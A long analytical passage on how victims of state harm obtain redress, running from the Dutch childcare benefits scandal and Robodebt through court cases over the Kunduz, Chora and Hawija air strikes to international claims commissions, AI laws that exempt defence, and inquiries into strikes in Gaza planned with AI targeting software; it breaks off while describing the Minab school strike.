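The Dutch National Ombudsman's first major finding concerned the tax authority's treatment of families, not the model. In September 2014 the authority stopped the benefits of some 232 families because it suspected the childminding agency they all used. Van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder (2017), in *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("No power play but fair play"), concluded for the Ombudsman that the authority had treated the families disproportionately harshly. The Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, recommended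 an apology and some compensation.

After Van Zutphen identified a serious injustice, the government responded mostly with letters. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Rapport Nationale ombudsman over gastouderopvang* (2017), a note prepared for the junior finance minister a month after his report, discusses the legal consequences of apologising to citizens. *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (2018), a reply to him from the Belastingdienst, the tax authority, shows that he was still asking about the apologies the next spring. The Ministerie van Financiën conceded in a 2018 answer that the benefits should not have stopped before anyone had checked whether the families were entitled to them. A speaker in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, counted six sets of parliamentary questions and reports from two ombudsmen in the five years before the tax authority apologised.

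The courts were slow too. For years the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law. Then it ruled on a family from the original group who, according to the tax authority, had not paid all of their childcare costs for 2014. The judges reasoned that the family could not pay for the last four months because the authority had cut off their benefit. The tax news site Nextens reported that van Zutphen used the ruling to repeat his 2017 request. Families in the original group began to receive compensation at the end of 2019, after an advisory committee backed it.

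By then journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL, together with a few persistent members of parliament, had shown that thousands of other parents, far beyond the one agency, had received the same treatment. A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials in public and reported in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice". Within a week the government promised €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim, and in January 2021 the whole cabinet resigned.

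### What repair costs

A flat €30,000 works somewhat like no-fault compensation, because a parent who qualifies does not have to prove what they lost. Many lost more than that, including jobs and homes, so the government added procedures for claiming further damage. The flat payment has been much easier to deliver. By February 2026 the government had finished the last main assessments of who was a victim, but the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament, acknowledged that some parents had been waiting a long time for a final settlement because of additional damage. A committee had advised speeding this up a year earlier. In March 2026 the ministry was still reporting to parliament on its efforts to give parents their own files.

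The operation had cost about €6.9 billion in total by the end of 2025, according to answers given to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house. The government expected the total to stay within €11.6 billion and aimed to finish by the end of 2027, so it planned to spend up to 40 per cent of the money in the last two years. The Ministry of Finance is responsible for both the tax authority and the repair. Australia's new settlement gives bodies outside government a larger role, since the court approved it and Gordon Legal decides the individual claims, but there too the people who want a full assessment face the longest wait.

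Fixed payments reach people harmed by a faulty program sooner and cost less to administer, but individual assessments can fairly compensate someone who lost a home. Offering both, as the two governments eventually did, seems sensible if there are enough staff for individual assessments from the start.

### What made the two governments pay

In Australia, lawsuits made the government pay people harmed by the Robodebt scheme. The Amato case stopped the scheme, the class action led to the refunds and the first compensation payment, and the appeal led to the second payment. The evidence for that appeal came from the royal commission, which was set up because voters had changed the government. The Ombudsman contributed little to these outcomes and probably delayed them.

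In the Netherlands, redress took pressure from parliament and the press. The National Ombudsman's 2017 report was right and gave critics an official finding to quote, but the larger payments, of €30,000, came more than three years later, and only when ministers were about to lose their jobs.

The Australian ombudsman therefore failed by reassuring a government that wanted reassurance, while the Dutch ombudsman did criticise the government but could not make it act promptly. Better access to files would help with the first problem. Any office that can only make recommendations faces the second, although its recommendations still seem worth having when members of parliament or lawyers are ready to take them up.

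Both schemes became famous because the ordinary checks had failed, so these two scandals cannot show how ombudsmen usually perform. Most ombudsman cases are small, and a department quietly cancelling one wrong bill after a letter from the ombudsman does not lead to a royal commission.

Even so, the victims had advantages over civilians bombed abroad, because they lived in the state that had harmed them. Hundreds of them could complain in the same month, and the volume of complaints was evidence that something was wrong. They could vote, so their members of parliament had a reason to listen. Because Robodebt had applied one rule to everyone, a single court case could expose the error in every debt based on that rule. The government usually had an address or a bank account for them, and in November 2025 it told Australians about the new settlement by post, email, text message and online government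 account.

Redress did not always reach people who could be contacted. In Australia, 125,000 people registered for the Robodebt settlement, less than a third of the almost 400,000 who had paid money under the scheme, although not all of those were necessarily eligible. Some may have moved or died, and others may not have wanted to open another letter about Robodebt.

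## Courts, commissions and claims bodies outside the government

Civilians bombed by a foreign air force cannot vote against the government responsible, and if that government is American they cannot sue it either. European judges have been more willing to hear such cases. Families from Afghanistan and Iraq have sued Germany and the Netherlands over air strikes, with very different results, mainly because the two countries have different rules on suing the state.

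### Kunduz, 2009

On 3 September 2009 Taliban fighters hijacked two fuel tankers near the German base at Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, and got them stuck in a riverbed. The base's commander, Colonel Georg Klein, feared that they would use the tankers to attack it. An informant told his staff by telephone that everyone around the tankers was an insurgent. The American pilots offered to fly low first as a warning, but the German side refused, and the pilots dropped two bombs before 2 a.m. Many of the people below were villagers collecting free fuel. The strike killed or injured around a hundred civilians, according to Just Security's *Kunduz Airstrike Before European Court of Human Rights*, and nobody ever established how many of the dead were fighters.

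In 2010 Germany paid about $5,000 to each of some 90 families without admitting any legal duty, the same sum American forces paid for each death in Uruzgan that year. Some relatives also sued in Germany. A father who had lost two children asked for €40,000, and a widow with six children asked for €50,000. They lost in two lower courts and appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

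That court rejected their claims on 6 October 2016, in a judgment that appears in English in Wedel's *Afghanistan, Bombing of a Civilian Truck*. According to a research note for the Bundestag, the German parliament, international law gives an individual no right to damages from a state. German law does make the state pay when an official wrongs somebody, but the judges held that this law does not cover foreigners whom German forces harm on armed missions abroad. They thought that the legislators had not had war in mind when they wrote it, and that a large number of claims could take spending decisions away from parliament.

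The second worry seems exaggerated. The state owes compensation only for wrongful acts, and German forces would have to commit a great many of them to strain the budget. The judges also thought that Klein had done nothing wrongful, because he had used the reconnaissance available to him. They could have dismissed the case on that ground without closing the courts to every later victim. Germany's Constitutional Court let the result stand in 2020 but doubted that such a broad exclusion was right.

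Abdul Hanan, whose sons aged 12 and 8 died in the strike, complained to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg about the investigation, not the bombing. The court interprets the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights as including a duty to investigate when a state kills somebody. German prosecutors had closed their criminal case against Klein in April 2010, a few weeks after opening it, because he had believed that only insurgents were at the tankers.

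The Convention normally protects people only on a state's own territory or under its control. In January 2021, in a case about the war between Russia and Georgia, the Strasbourg court held that bombing people during active fighting does not by itself bring them under the attacker's jurisdiction. A few weeks later, in *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the court nevertheless held that a combination of features obliged Germany to investigate properly. Germany had kept the sole right to prosecute its soldiers, so the Afghan authorities could not legally investigate, and the law of war and German law both required Germany to do so.

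The court decided unanimously that Germany had sufficiently investigated the Kunduz attack, according to the press release reprinted in Blätter's *Die deutschen Ermittlungen zum Kunduz-Angriff waren ausreichend* (2021). The judges disapproved of the part Klein and his unit played in the first inquiries at the scene. But the criminal case depended on what he believed when he gave the order, and the radio recordings and the aircraft's video, which he could not have altered, supported his account.

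Eleven years after Hanan's sons died, the European Court of Human Rights, the only court outside Germany that would hear him, found that Germany had investigated their deaths adequately. The Berlin human rights group ECCHR, in *European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany's responsibility* (2021), regretted the outcome but welcomed the principle that Germany had to investigate. Later victims can use that principle to demand a decent inquiry, but it does not entitle them to money or to a ruling on the strike itself.

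### Chora, 2007

Dutch law lets foreigners sue the state over a bombing. In June 2007 Taliban fighters attacked the Chora valley in Uruzgan, where a few platoons of Dutch soldiers were stationed. After a day of fighting, the Dutch commander decided to hold the valley and requested air strikes on targets identified earlier, some of which his troops could no longer see. Before dawn on 17 June, F-16s dropped 28 guided bombs, 18 of them on six or seven walled family compounds. Three attacks between 3:10 and 3:43 destroyed the compound the Dutch had numbered 4131. Villagers told a Dutch damage assessor that 18 people had died there.

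Survivors and relatives sued, and the district court in The Hague held the state liable (Rechtbank Den Haag, 2022). The court asked whether a reasonable commander, with the information he had that night, could have regarded the compound as a military target. The claimants had the burden of proof, but once they said that nobody was fighting from the compound, the state had to explain in detail why it had thought otherwise.

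The state could show that someone had fired from the neighbourhood about 20 hours and again about 15 hours before the bombing. The judges found that this did not prove anyone had fired from the compound, since the Taliban were moving past it, and that the information was too old. The state's lawyers conceded that it would have needed more recent information. They argued that there must have been intelligence about a Taliban commander inside, but they could not confirm that it had existed or say when it had arrived. The report by the soldier who cleared the attack listed the source of the target only as "By own troops in front".

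The court therefore had to assume that the bombing was unlawful. It stressed that it had not found that the compound was a purely civilian building or that a war crime had been committed.

The court in The Hague held missing information against the state, which had chosen the target and kept the files, whereas American assessments of strikes in Iraq and Syria usually held it against the person who reported a death. The ruling also shows why a general inquiry may be of little use to one family. The claimants got the court to examine one house, while earlier inquiries by the Dutch military, NATO, and the UN jointly with an Afghan human rights body had examined the battle. Dutch prosecutors had concluded that the soldiers acted lawfully. A NATO commander's inquiry criticised unobserved artillery fire, but his superiors overruled it.

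Just Security's *Dutch Court, Applying IHL, Delivers Civil Judgment for Victims of 2007 Afghanistan Attack* reports that some Dutch soldiers complained that judges with hindsight do not understand combat, and that the legal scholar Marten Zwanenburg thought the duty to keep records was a heavy one. That concern is fair for a patrol under fire but carries less weight here, because the fighting had died down hours earlier and the Dutch had time to choose among numbered compounds. The government did not appeal, and the defence minister promised better archives.

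The judgment left the amount of compensation to separate proceedings. The state had already made an ex gratia payment of $10,000 in 2007. According to the Lieber Institute's *The Dutch Chora Judgment* (2023), the payment document ruled out any further claim, yet the court let the families sue without discussing that clause. It is unclear whether a properly signed waiver would have stopped them, so a government could still try to use a small early payment to avoid paying more later.

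The claimants lost on one point. They argued, as Hanan had, that the state had failed in its duty to investigate. The Hague court found no such duty, partly because nobody had reported a war crime and there were no grounds to suspect one. This creates a circular problem for families, because often only an investigation can uncover such grounds.

### Hawija, 2015

In Hawija the Dutch clearly had a military target, a factory where the Islamic State built car bombs. The families there therefore have the harder task of showing that the civilian harm the Dutch should have expected was excessive, or that the Dutch took too little care to foresee it. Explosives in the factory caused a second, far larger blast that wrecked the surrounding districts. The official estimate is 70 civilian deaths, while PAX and the families' lawyers use a count of at least 85.

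After journalists revealed in 2019 that Dutch aircraft had dropped the bombs, parliament called for an independent inquiry, and the government appointed one under former minister Winnie Sorgdrager. The Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025) reported more than four years later. According to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Victims of Hawija bombing vs State of The Netherlands*, the commission found that nobody had consulted a legal adviser before the decision to bomb, or run computer simulations or expert analyses of the risk of secondary explosions, although the government had said otherwise. The foundation helps pay for the survivors' lawsuit. The commission also concluded that the defence minister of 2015 had given parliament incomplete and incorrect information about the number of civilian casualties, according to DutchNews' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija*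 (2025).

A few weeks after the report, the ministry turned out to have aircraft video of the site that the commission had not seen. According to a letter from the Dutch Ministry of Defence to parliament, the minister ordered a second inquiry into what had happened to the footage, and Sorgdrager's commission reopened its own inquiry and delivered an addendum on 26 January 2026. Even an official commission with years to work depended on the ministry to tell it what was in the ministry's archive.

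The commission could not award anyone money, but its report led to a formal apology in March 2025. Early in 2026 the defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, went to Hawija to apologise in person, according to PAX's *Dutch Minister of Defense travels to Hawija to apologise*. The survivors PAX had interviewed had asked for that and for payments to each family, which they still do not get.

According to the Iraqi outlet Shafaq News, Brekelmans said that Dutch law did not allow individual payments to everyone affected. His successor, Dilan Yeşilgöz, told parliament in June 2026 that payments could set a precedent and would be hard to make without being arbitrary. Dagelijksestandaard.nl's *Defensie blijft tegen individuele compensatie Hawija* (2026) reports that two parties in her coalition had no objection to individual payments.

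The practical difficulty may be smaller than she suggested. In April 2026 journalists claimed that there was enough information to identify individual victims, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de minister van Defensie* (2026). A member of parliament then asked why the ministry had never contacted the compensation office in Kirkuk, the provincial capital (Dobbe, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2026).

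The Netherlands has already paid individuals. In 2020 it agreed to compensate Basim Razzo, whom the United States had offered $15,000 for four dead relatives, because Dutch aircraft had bombed his family's homes in Mosul by mistake. The press put the sum at about €1 million. Yeşilgöz herself apologised to the families of seven civilians killed by a Dutch strike in Mosul in March 2016, and promised them money, after new information showed that the target was not legitimate (DutchNews' *Dutch apologise to victims of Mosul bombing in 2016*; the death toll comes from PAX's *The Netherlands offers apologies and compensation to the families of the victims*). Dutch policy is therefore to pay families when the target was not legitimate, and to fund community projects when a strike on a legitimate target killed civilians nearby. This distinction follows the law of war, but to a bereaved family it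 must look about as arbitrary as anything the minister was trying to avoid.

The lawsuit could change this. Survivors sued in February 2022 (the foundation's page gives both 11 and 25 as the number of claimants), and some travelled to The Hague to testify in October 2023. In January 2024 the court ordered the state to produce documents supporting its claim that the Dutch military could not have known the bombing would hit civilians. PAX's *Court orders the Netherlands to provide more evidence in Hawija case* took this as a warning that a government can no longer point to its allies and must see the information behind a target for itself. The foundation lists the case as ongoing, with no date for the next hearing. If the judges find that the Dutch could not have foreseen the blast, the families will lose regardless of how many people died.

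### Bodies that handle claims in bulk

A lawsuit settles the claims of a few families, but a war or massacre may leave thousands of families with claims. In July 1995, Dutch peacekeepers at Srebrenica let men who had sheltered in their compound be taken away by Bosnian Serb forces, who murdered them. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court held the state liable for ten per cent of the relatives' loss, because it estimated that the men would have had a ten per cent chance of surviving if the peacekeepers had let them stay.

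The government set up a compensation commission to carry out the ruling, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de ministers van Defensie en van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2024). The commission received 8,135 applications and approved 2,374, from relatives of 612 of the dead. It paid a little over €25 million, or roughly €10,500 per approved application. Under the usual rule, which requires that a wrong probably caused the harm, the relatives would have received nothing for a ten per cent chance. Liability in proportion to probability might also suit a strike in which a program's error was only one of several possible causes.

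Two larger schemes cover whole invasions. The UN Security Council created the UN Compensation Commission in 1991, after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Ukraine's supporters are trying to set up a similar body without the Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

| | Kuwait | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Who files | Mostly governments, on behalf of their people and companies; UN agencies for some who had no government to do it | People apply themselves through a Ukrainian government portal; companies and the state can also claim |
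| What they must prove | For small claims, little more than the fact and date of the loss; for larger ones, its value | Damage, loss or injury in Ukraine since 24 February 2022, caused by Russia's unlawful acts |
| Who decides | Panels of commissioners, subject to a council with the same members as the Security Council | A register in The Hague records claims; a separate claims commission is to decide them |
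| Who pays | Iraq, from a share of its oil exports, at first up to 30 per cent | Unsettled; many governments want Russia's frozen assets to pay |
| Result | About $52 billion to some 1.5 million claimants | The register opened to claims in April 2024; no awards yet |

The Kuwait commission handled about 2.7 million claims without examining most of them individually. A person who had to flee Iraq or Kuwait could claim a fixed sum, normally $2,500, and staff used computers to compare the claims with travel records. Where records were incomplete, they checked samples and applied the results to the rest. Families of the dead could get a quick payment of $2,500 per person, up to $10,000 per family, with a simple document, or file a larger claim with more evidence. The commission paid small individual claims first, then oil companies and governments. It made the last payment in 2022.

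Claimants did not have to show who had dropped a particular bomb or whether the attack was lawful. The Security Council had declared Iraq liable for the direct results of its invasion, so Iraq paid for damage caused by either side's military operations. Families like those in Khashamir or Hawija cannot benefit from such a rule, because no international body has declared the whole campaign unlawful.

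The scheme was also one-sided. Iraqis could not normally claim, so the commission could do nothing for the relatives of the more than 400 civilians killed by American bombs in an air-raid shelter at Amiriyah, in Baghdad, in February 1991. Iraq had little say in the proceedings, and its oil money went abroad while its own people lived under sanctions.

Iraq paid because it had lost the war and the Security Council controlled its oil sales. Without such leverage, an award may go unpaid. Ethiopia and Eritrea agreed to set up a claims commission after their 1998–2000 war, and in 2009 it awarded each side more than $160 million, but neither country paid.

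Ukraine's claimants may face the same difficulty. In December 2025, 34 countries and the European Union signed a convention to create the claims commission. The convention needs 25 ratifications to take effect. Western governments have frozen about $300 billion of Russian state assets, but a state's central bank reserves abroad have separate immunity, and governments disagree about whether they may confiscate them. Until they decide, claimants can record losses, such as the loss of a flat, but cannot collect compensation.

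### Time, money, borders and secrets

Every one of these bodies has been slow.

| Harm | Outside body | Time from harm to outcome | What claimants got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srebrenica, 1995 | Dutch courts, then a compensation commission | 24 years to the final ruling, 29 to the end of the scheme | About €10,500 per approved application |
| Chora, 2007 | District court in The Hague | 15 years | A finding of liability, with the amount still to be set |
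| Kunduz, 2009 | German courts, then the European Court of Human Rights | 7 years, then 11 | No damages |
| Hawija, 2015 | Independent commission; district court in The Hague | Nearly 10 years to the report; no judgment after 11 | An apology |

Delay also hurts claimants directly. One of the Chora claimants died in 2017, and his Dutch lawyer, who had not heard, wrote to the state on his behalf the following year. He had made his claim by letter in February 2012, four months before the five-year limit expired. Three others did not write until 2017, and the court allowed their claims only because they rested on the same facts as his. Without his 2012 letter, all of them would probably have lost. The state also disputed that the man in the letters was the man in the lawsuit, because translators had spelled his name differently.

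Few families could bring such a case alone. The Nuhanovic Foundation has paid for local investigations into the Hawija strike since 2019. The Hague court ordered the state to pay about €3,400 in costs for the two Chora cases together, a standard allowance that can hardly have covered three years of litigation. Lawyers and charities choose which cases to take and have good reason to prefer strikes that journalists have already investigated, so a family whose house nobody has written about will rarely find a lawyer in The Hague.

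Jurisdiction is the next barrier. The Dutch courts could hear the Chora and Hawija claims because the defendant was the Dutch state. Sovereign immunity would have barred a claim there against the United States, which planned the Hawija strike. Victims' access to a court therefore depends on which coalition member's aircraft dropped the bomb, which the coalition may keep secret. The European Court of Human Rights took a wider view of jurisdiction in 2025, when it held Russia responsible for attacks in Ukraine, but by then Russia had left the Convention and was ignoring the court's judgments.

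The use of secret evidence is still mostly untested in these courts. In the Chora case the judges remarked that the state had not claimed it was withholding intelligence to protect informants. A state that made and supported that claim might do better. In the Hawija case the court has told the state to set out exactly what its officers knew about the risk of a second explosion, and to indicate where secrecy prevents it from saying more, while keeping the officers' names confidential. An American court would probably have demanded less, given the state secrets privilege. But the judges still depend on the state's description of the material they may not see, and some of the intelligence belongs to allies.

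### War torts

In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that an autonomous weapon might commit a serious violation of the law of war without anyone having intended it or been reckless. Nobody would then be guilty of a war crime, because war crimes require a guilty mind. Ordinary law has torts as well as crimes, so a driver who injures a pedestrian may have to pay even if he does not deserve prison. Crootof proposed a similar new liability for states, which a court could establish for serious violations without convicting anyone. She called these violations "war torts".

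*War Torts* (2022) goes further and proposes that states pay for the civilian harm they cause in armed conflict, whether or not the act was lawful and whatever weapon they used. The Hawija families would then need to show only that Dutch bombs caused their losses, whereas under the earlier version they would also need to show that the strike broke the law.

An incident in Kunduz province in January 2010 shows the kind of case she has in mind, although it involved no AI. When a minibus approached a German checkpoint and did not stop, soldiers fired warning shots, which hit the vehicle. A later check found that the weapon mount was probably misaligned, most likely because of strong vibration on unpaved roads. Prosecutors dropped the case against the gunner, and the government told the Bundestag that Germany had paid $1,750. Nobody had committed a crime, the equipment had probably failed, and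 officials decided how much the family received.

A no-fault compensation fund could achieve much the same as the second version without a court. The United States has one for vaccines. A tax on each dose, 75 cents for each disease it prevents, funds payments to people with certain injuries. If the injury is on an official list and appeared within a set time, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. Congress created the fund because lawsuits were driving manufacturers to stop making vaccines that the country needed. A fund for air strikes would follow the same logic, because the state wants to continue an activity that it knows will hurt some innocent people.

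Governments would have to agree to any of this, and the countries that bomb most have the least reason to. Governments have accepted strict liability before. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a space object must pay for damage it does on the ground, whether or not the state was at fault. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars and the Soviet Union paid 3 million. Reciprocity gave states a reason to accept that treaty, because a satellite could fall on any of them. It gives the United States little reason to accept a similar rule for drone strikes, because it does not expect foreign drones over its own territory. A more plausible route is for one country to pass its own law, as the Dutch parliament could do now for Hawija.

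Compensation for deaths in an air campaign like the American one in Yemen in 2025 would be modest. The Pentagon acknowledged 153 deaths there and said it had hit more than 1,000 targets. At $100,000 per death, the total would be $15.3 million, or at most about $15,000 per target, far less than a guided missile costs. Payments for injuries and damaged houses would add to this. At the same rate, compensation for 50,000 civilian deaths in a long ground war would cost $5 billion. A fund could pay less per person when there are more claims, as the Kuwait commission did by setting low fixed sums.

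The effect on behaviour is harder to predict. Crootof expects states to take more care if they have to pay, as companies do when they are liable for accidents. But liability limited to autonomous weapons might encourage commanders to use less accurate weapons that are not classed as autonomous, and it would lead to disputes over whether a system was in autonomous mode. Her second version avoids that problem because it ignores the type of weapon. Any scheme that charges the state for each death also gives it a reason to undercount deaths, which the Pentagon's assessments already tended to do. The body that decides claims would therefore have to accept evidence from relatives and neighbours, and the state could not be the only judge of whether its aircraft were there.

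Another objection, that the scheme would encourage armed groups to hide among civilians, seems weak. Each civilian death would now lose their enemy money as well as sympathy, but such groups already gain far more from the publicity than they would from adding a few million dollars to an enemy's expenses.

The objection most likely to defeat a fund politically is that it might pay the families of fighters. Crootof's scheme covers civilians, so someone must decide who was a civilian. If the state decides, the family of a misidentified civilian will again get nothing. The fund could instead presume that the dead were civilians unless the state shows otherwise, in line with the law of war's presumption in cases of doubt. Some fighters' families would then receive money. Germany seems to have accepted this risk at Kunduz, where it paid some 90 families although nobody knew how many of the dead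 had belonged to the Taliban. Fighters' young children have done nothing wrong either, but few parliaments would want to approve payments on that basis.

### AI laws that leave out defence

The new laws on artificial intelligence do not help much because they leave out military uses. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company operates them. The Act does apply if an army's software is later put to civilian use, such as policing. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature the same year, excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, provided those activities respect international law.

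The AI Act treats software that helps decide who receives public benefits as high-risk, and gives people the right to an explanation of how such a system affected a decision about them. It also lets anyone who suspects a breach complain to a national regulator. The Council of Europe convention requires accessible remedies and enough documentation for people to contest decisions. A Dutch parent wrongly flagged by a fraud model would now have several of the rights that parents lacked in 2014, but a family in Iraq whose house a program proposed as a target would have none of them, even if the same company had built both systems.

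The exemption has a legal basis in the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states. The AI Act's preamble also calls public international law the more appropriate framework for regulating military AI. That may be right for deciding which weapons are lawful, but it is less convincing for redress, because international law, as the German judges read it in the Kunduz case, gives the victims themselves no right to compensation.

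## Investigations after AI-supported strikes in Gaza and Iran

Because the new AI laws exempt defence, the armed forces that carry out strikes planned with targeting software also conduct most of the inquiries into them. Israel has used such software on a large scale in Gaza, as has the United States in Iran. That does not mean the software caused any particular death, and people disagree about how much it mattered in each war.

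### Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli military has at least two programs that help it find targets in Gaza. Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other sites. In November 2023 the military said on its website that the program extracts intelligence automatically and makes a recommendation to an analyst, with the goal of a complete match between the recommendation and the analyst's own identification. This match is an odd measure of quality, since it would also improve if analysts stopped disagreeing with the program. Aviv Kochavi, chief of staff until early 2023, told an interviewer that the military used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war a machine produced 100 in a day.

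In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham described the Israeli military's Lavender program in +972, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine, after interviewing six Israeli intelligence officers. They said it scored residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. By their account, officers checked a sample by hand, found the program right about 90 per cent of the time, and received permission to rely on it. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure the target was a man. Some also said commanders would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a low-ranking fighter.

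At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake. The military did not attack everyone it had marked, so that figure is not an estimate of wrongful deaths. The true error rate could be higher, because the sample only compared the program's results with the judgments of analysts, who can also be wrong.

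The military gave The Guardian a very different account, denying that it used AI to identify fighters or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must check independently that each target is lawful. Anyone with access to the program could quickly find out whether it scores people, but the military has not publicly let an outside body examine it. The six officers gave detailed accounts, though anonymously, and the military has an obvious interest in denying them.

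### How Israel examines its own strikes

The Israeli military set up its Fact-Finding Assessment Mechanism during the 2014 Gaza war, after an official commission led by the retired judge Jacob Turkel recommended a faster way to decide which incidents needed a criminal investigation. A general heads the mechanism, and its teams of officers must come from outside the chain of command of the operation they examine. They collect records and accounts and pass their findings to the Military Advocate General, the military's chief lawyer, who can close the case, recommend discipline or order the military police to open a criminal investigation. The Advocate General can skip the fact-finding if a crime is obvious, such as looting or beating a prisoner.

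On paper, Israel's procedure is better for victims than the American one. Anyone can file a complaint, usually through a human rights group, and a complainant can ask the attorney general and then the Supreme Court to overturn a decision to close the case.

Critics object most to the Advocate General's office both advising commanders on which attacks are lawful and later deciding whether an attack was a crime. If its lawyers approved a procedure for using a targeting program, a finding that the procedure was unlawful would count against them too. The military answers that different lawyers do the two jobs, and that the attorney general, a civilian, supervises the Advocate General's legal work.

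The office also faces outside pressure. In October 2025 the Advocate General, Yifat Tomer-Yerushalmi, resigned after admitting that she had approved the leak of a video from a case against soldiers accused of abusing a detainee. She wrote that she had wanted to counter false propaganda against the military's prosecutors, whom government politicians had attacked for bringing the case. Leaking evidence was a serious breach, whatever her reasons, but the episode suggests that military lawyers can expect little support when they prosecute soldiers from their own side.

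The mechanism has a nearly complete record for only one large campaign before the present one, the 2014 war. The Advocate General received about 500 complaints concerning some 360 incidents, and only three soldiers faced charges, all over a theft of cash. B'Tselem, an Israeli human rights group, had sent the military complaints for 25 years but stopped in 2016 because it had concluded that the system mainly protected the people it was supposed to investigate.

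### The counts from the present war

Action on Armed Violence, a British research group, searched English-language news for cases in which the Israeli military said it was investigating, or would investigate, civilian harm or other wrongdoing in Gaza or the West Bank. It found 52 cases between October 2023 and the end of June 2025, involving 1,303 Palestinian deaths.

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
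| Prison sentence | 1 |
| Other finding of error or wrongdoing | 5 |
| Closed without finding fault | 7 |
| Under review, or no reported outcome | 39 |
| Total | 52 |

The group's headline figure of 88 per cent combines investigations that had stalled with those that had closed without finding fault, which are quite different outcomes. The military found something wrong in six of the 13 cases with a known result, which is not a bad rate. The 39 cases without a result are stronger evidence against the system. They included the deaths of at least 112 people queuing for flour in Gaza City in February 2024, 16 months before the count ended. The only prison sentence, of seven months, went to a reservist who had abused detainees, so none of these cases had led to prison for an air strike.

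The military replied that it examines every exceptional incident in which it suspects a breach of the law, and that its police had opened dozens of criminal investigations, most still in progress. That may well be true, and a sample from English-language news will miss cases that no foreign journalist covered. The military could settle the matter by publishing a full list of the cases.

The Israeli military can investigate quickly when it wants to. On 1 April 2024 Israeli drones hit three cars of the aid group World Central Kitchen and killed seven workers, most of them foreigners. The fact-finding mechanism reported to the chief of staff within days, and on 5 April the military dismissed two officers and reprimanded three more senior ones. It said that an operator had mistaken a bag for a gun. The victims' governments, including those of Australia, Britain, Poland and the United States,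 had immediately demanded answers, whereas the families of the people in the flour queue had no comparable government support.

None of the outcomes announced in those 21 months addressed what Gospel or Lavender had contributed to a strike. An inquiry into a single incident may never reach that question, because the important decisions about such a program are general ones, such as how long an officer must spend checking a name and how many civilian deaths are acceptable in a strike on a junior fighter. An officer who spent 20 seconds on a name may have been following instructions.

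Palestinians in Gaza cannot get compensation through Israel's civil courts. Israeli law exempts the state from paying for harm caused by acts of war, and a 2012 amendment extended the exemption so that residents of territory the government declares hostile cannot sue at all. The Supreme Court upheld the amendment in 2022, in a case brought for a boy whom Israeli soldiers had shot and paralysed in 2014.

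### When the International Criminal Court may act

A weak domestic investigation can allow a case to go ahead at the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which tries individuals for war crimes and other grave crimes. Under the principle of complementarity, the court takes a case only when states do not deal with it properly. A domestic investigation therefore affects whether a case is admissible, meaning whether the court may go ahead with it. It does not affect the court's jurisdiction, which depends mainly on where the crime happened and the suspect's nationality.

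Under Article 17 of the court's statute, a case is inadmissible if a state with jurisdiction is investigating or prosecuting it, or has investigated and decided not to prosecute. This does not apply if the state is unwilling or unable to investigate or prosecute genuinely. Signs of unwillingness include proceedings meant to shield the suspect, unjustified delay, and a lack of independence. The judges also require the state's case to concern the same person and substantially the same conduct, so an inquiry into a drone operator would not block a case against the general who wrote the operator's instructions.

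Israel has not joined the International Criminal Court, but the court accepts Palestine as a member and so claims jurisdiction over crimes in Gaza. In November 2024 it issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, mainly over the denial of food and other necessities to civilians. Israel disputes the court's jurisdiction. It also argued that the prosecutor should have notified it again after October 2023, so that it could ask him to defer to its own investigations. The appeals judges rejected that argument in December 2025. They held that the prosecutor's 2021 notice to Israel already covered the war, and Israel had not asked for a deferral then.

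The fact-finding mechanism probably does more to protect soldiers and junior officers from the court than to protect ministers. If the Advocate General genuinely investigates a pilot and clears him, the court should not prosecute him. If the mechanism's inquiry takes years, the prosecutor can cite the delay as a reason to pursue the case. Higher-ranking people approve the rules for using a targeting program, so a case about those rules would be the hardest for Israel to block unless it investigated those people. The prosecutor would still have to prove their guilt, which is difficult when they can say they believed the program worked.

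The court offers victims a distant form of redress at best. It can order a convicted person to pay reparations, but not a state, and it has no police to make arrests.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), school staff had heard that Tehran was being bombed and telephoned parents to collect their children early. State media announced the closure of all schools at 10:15.

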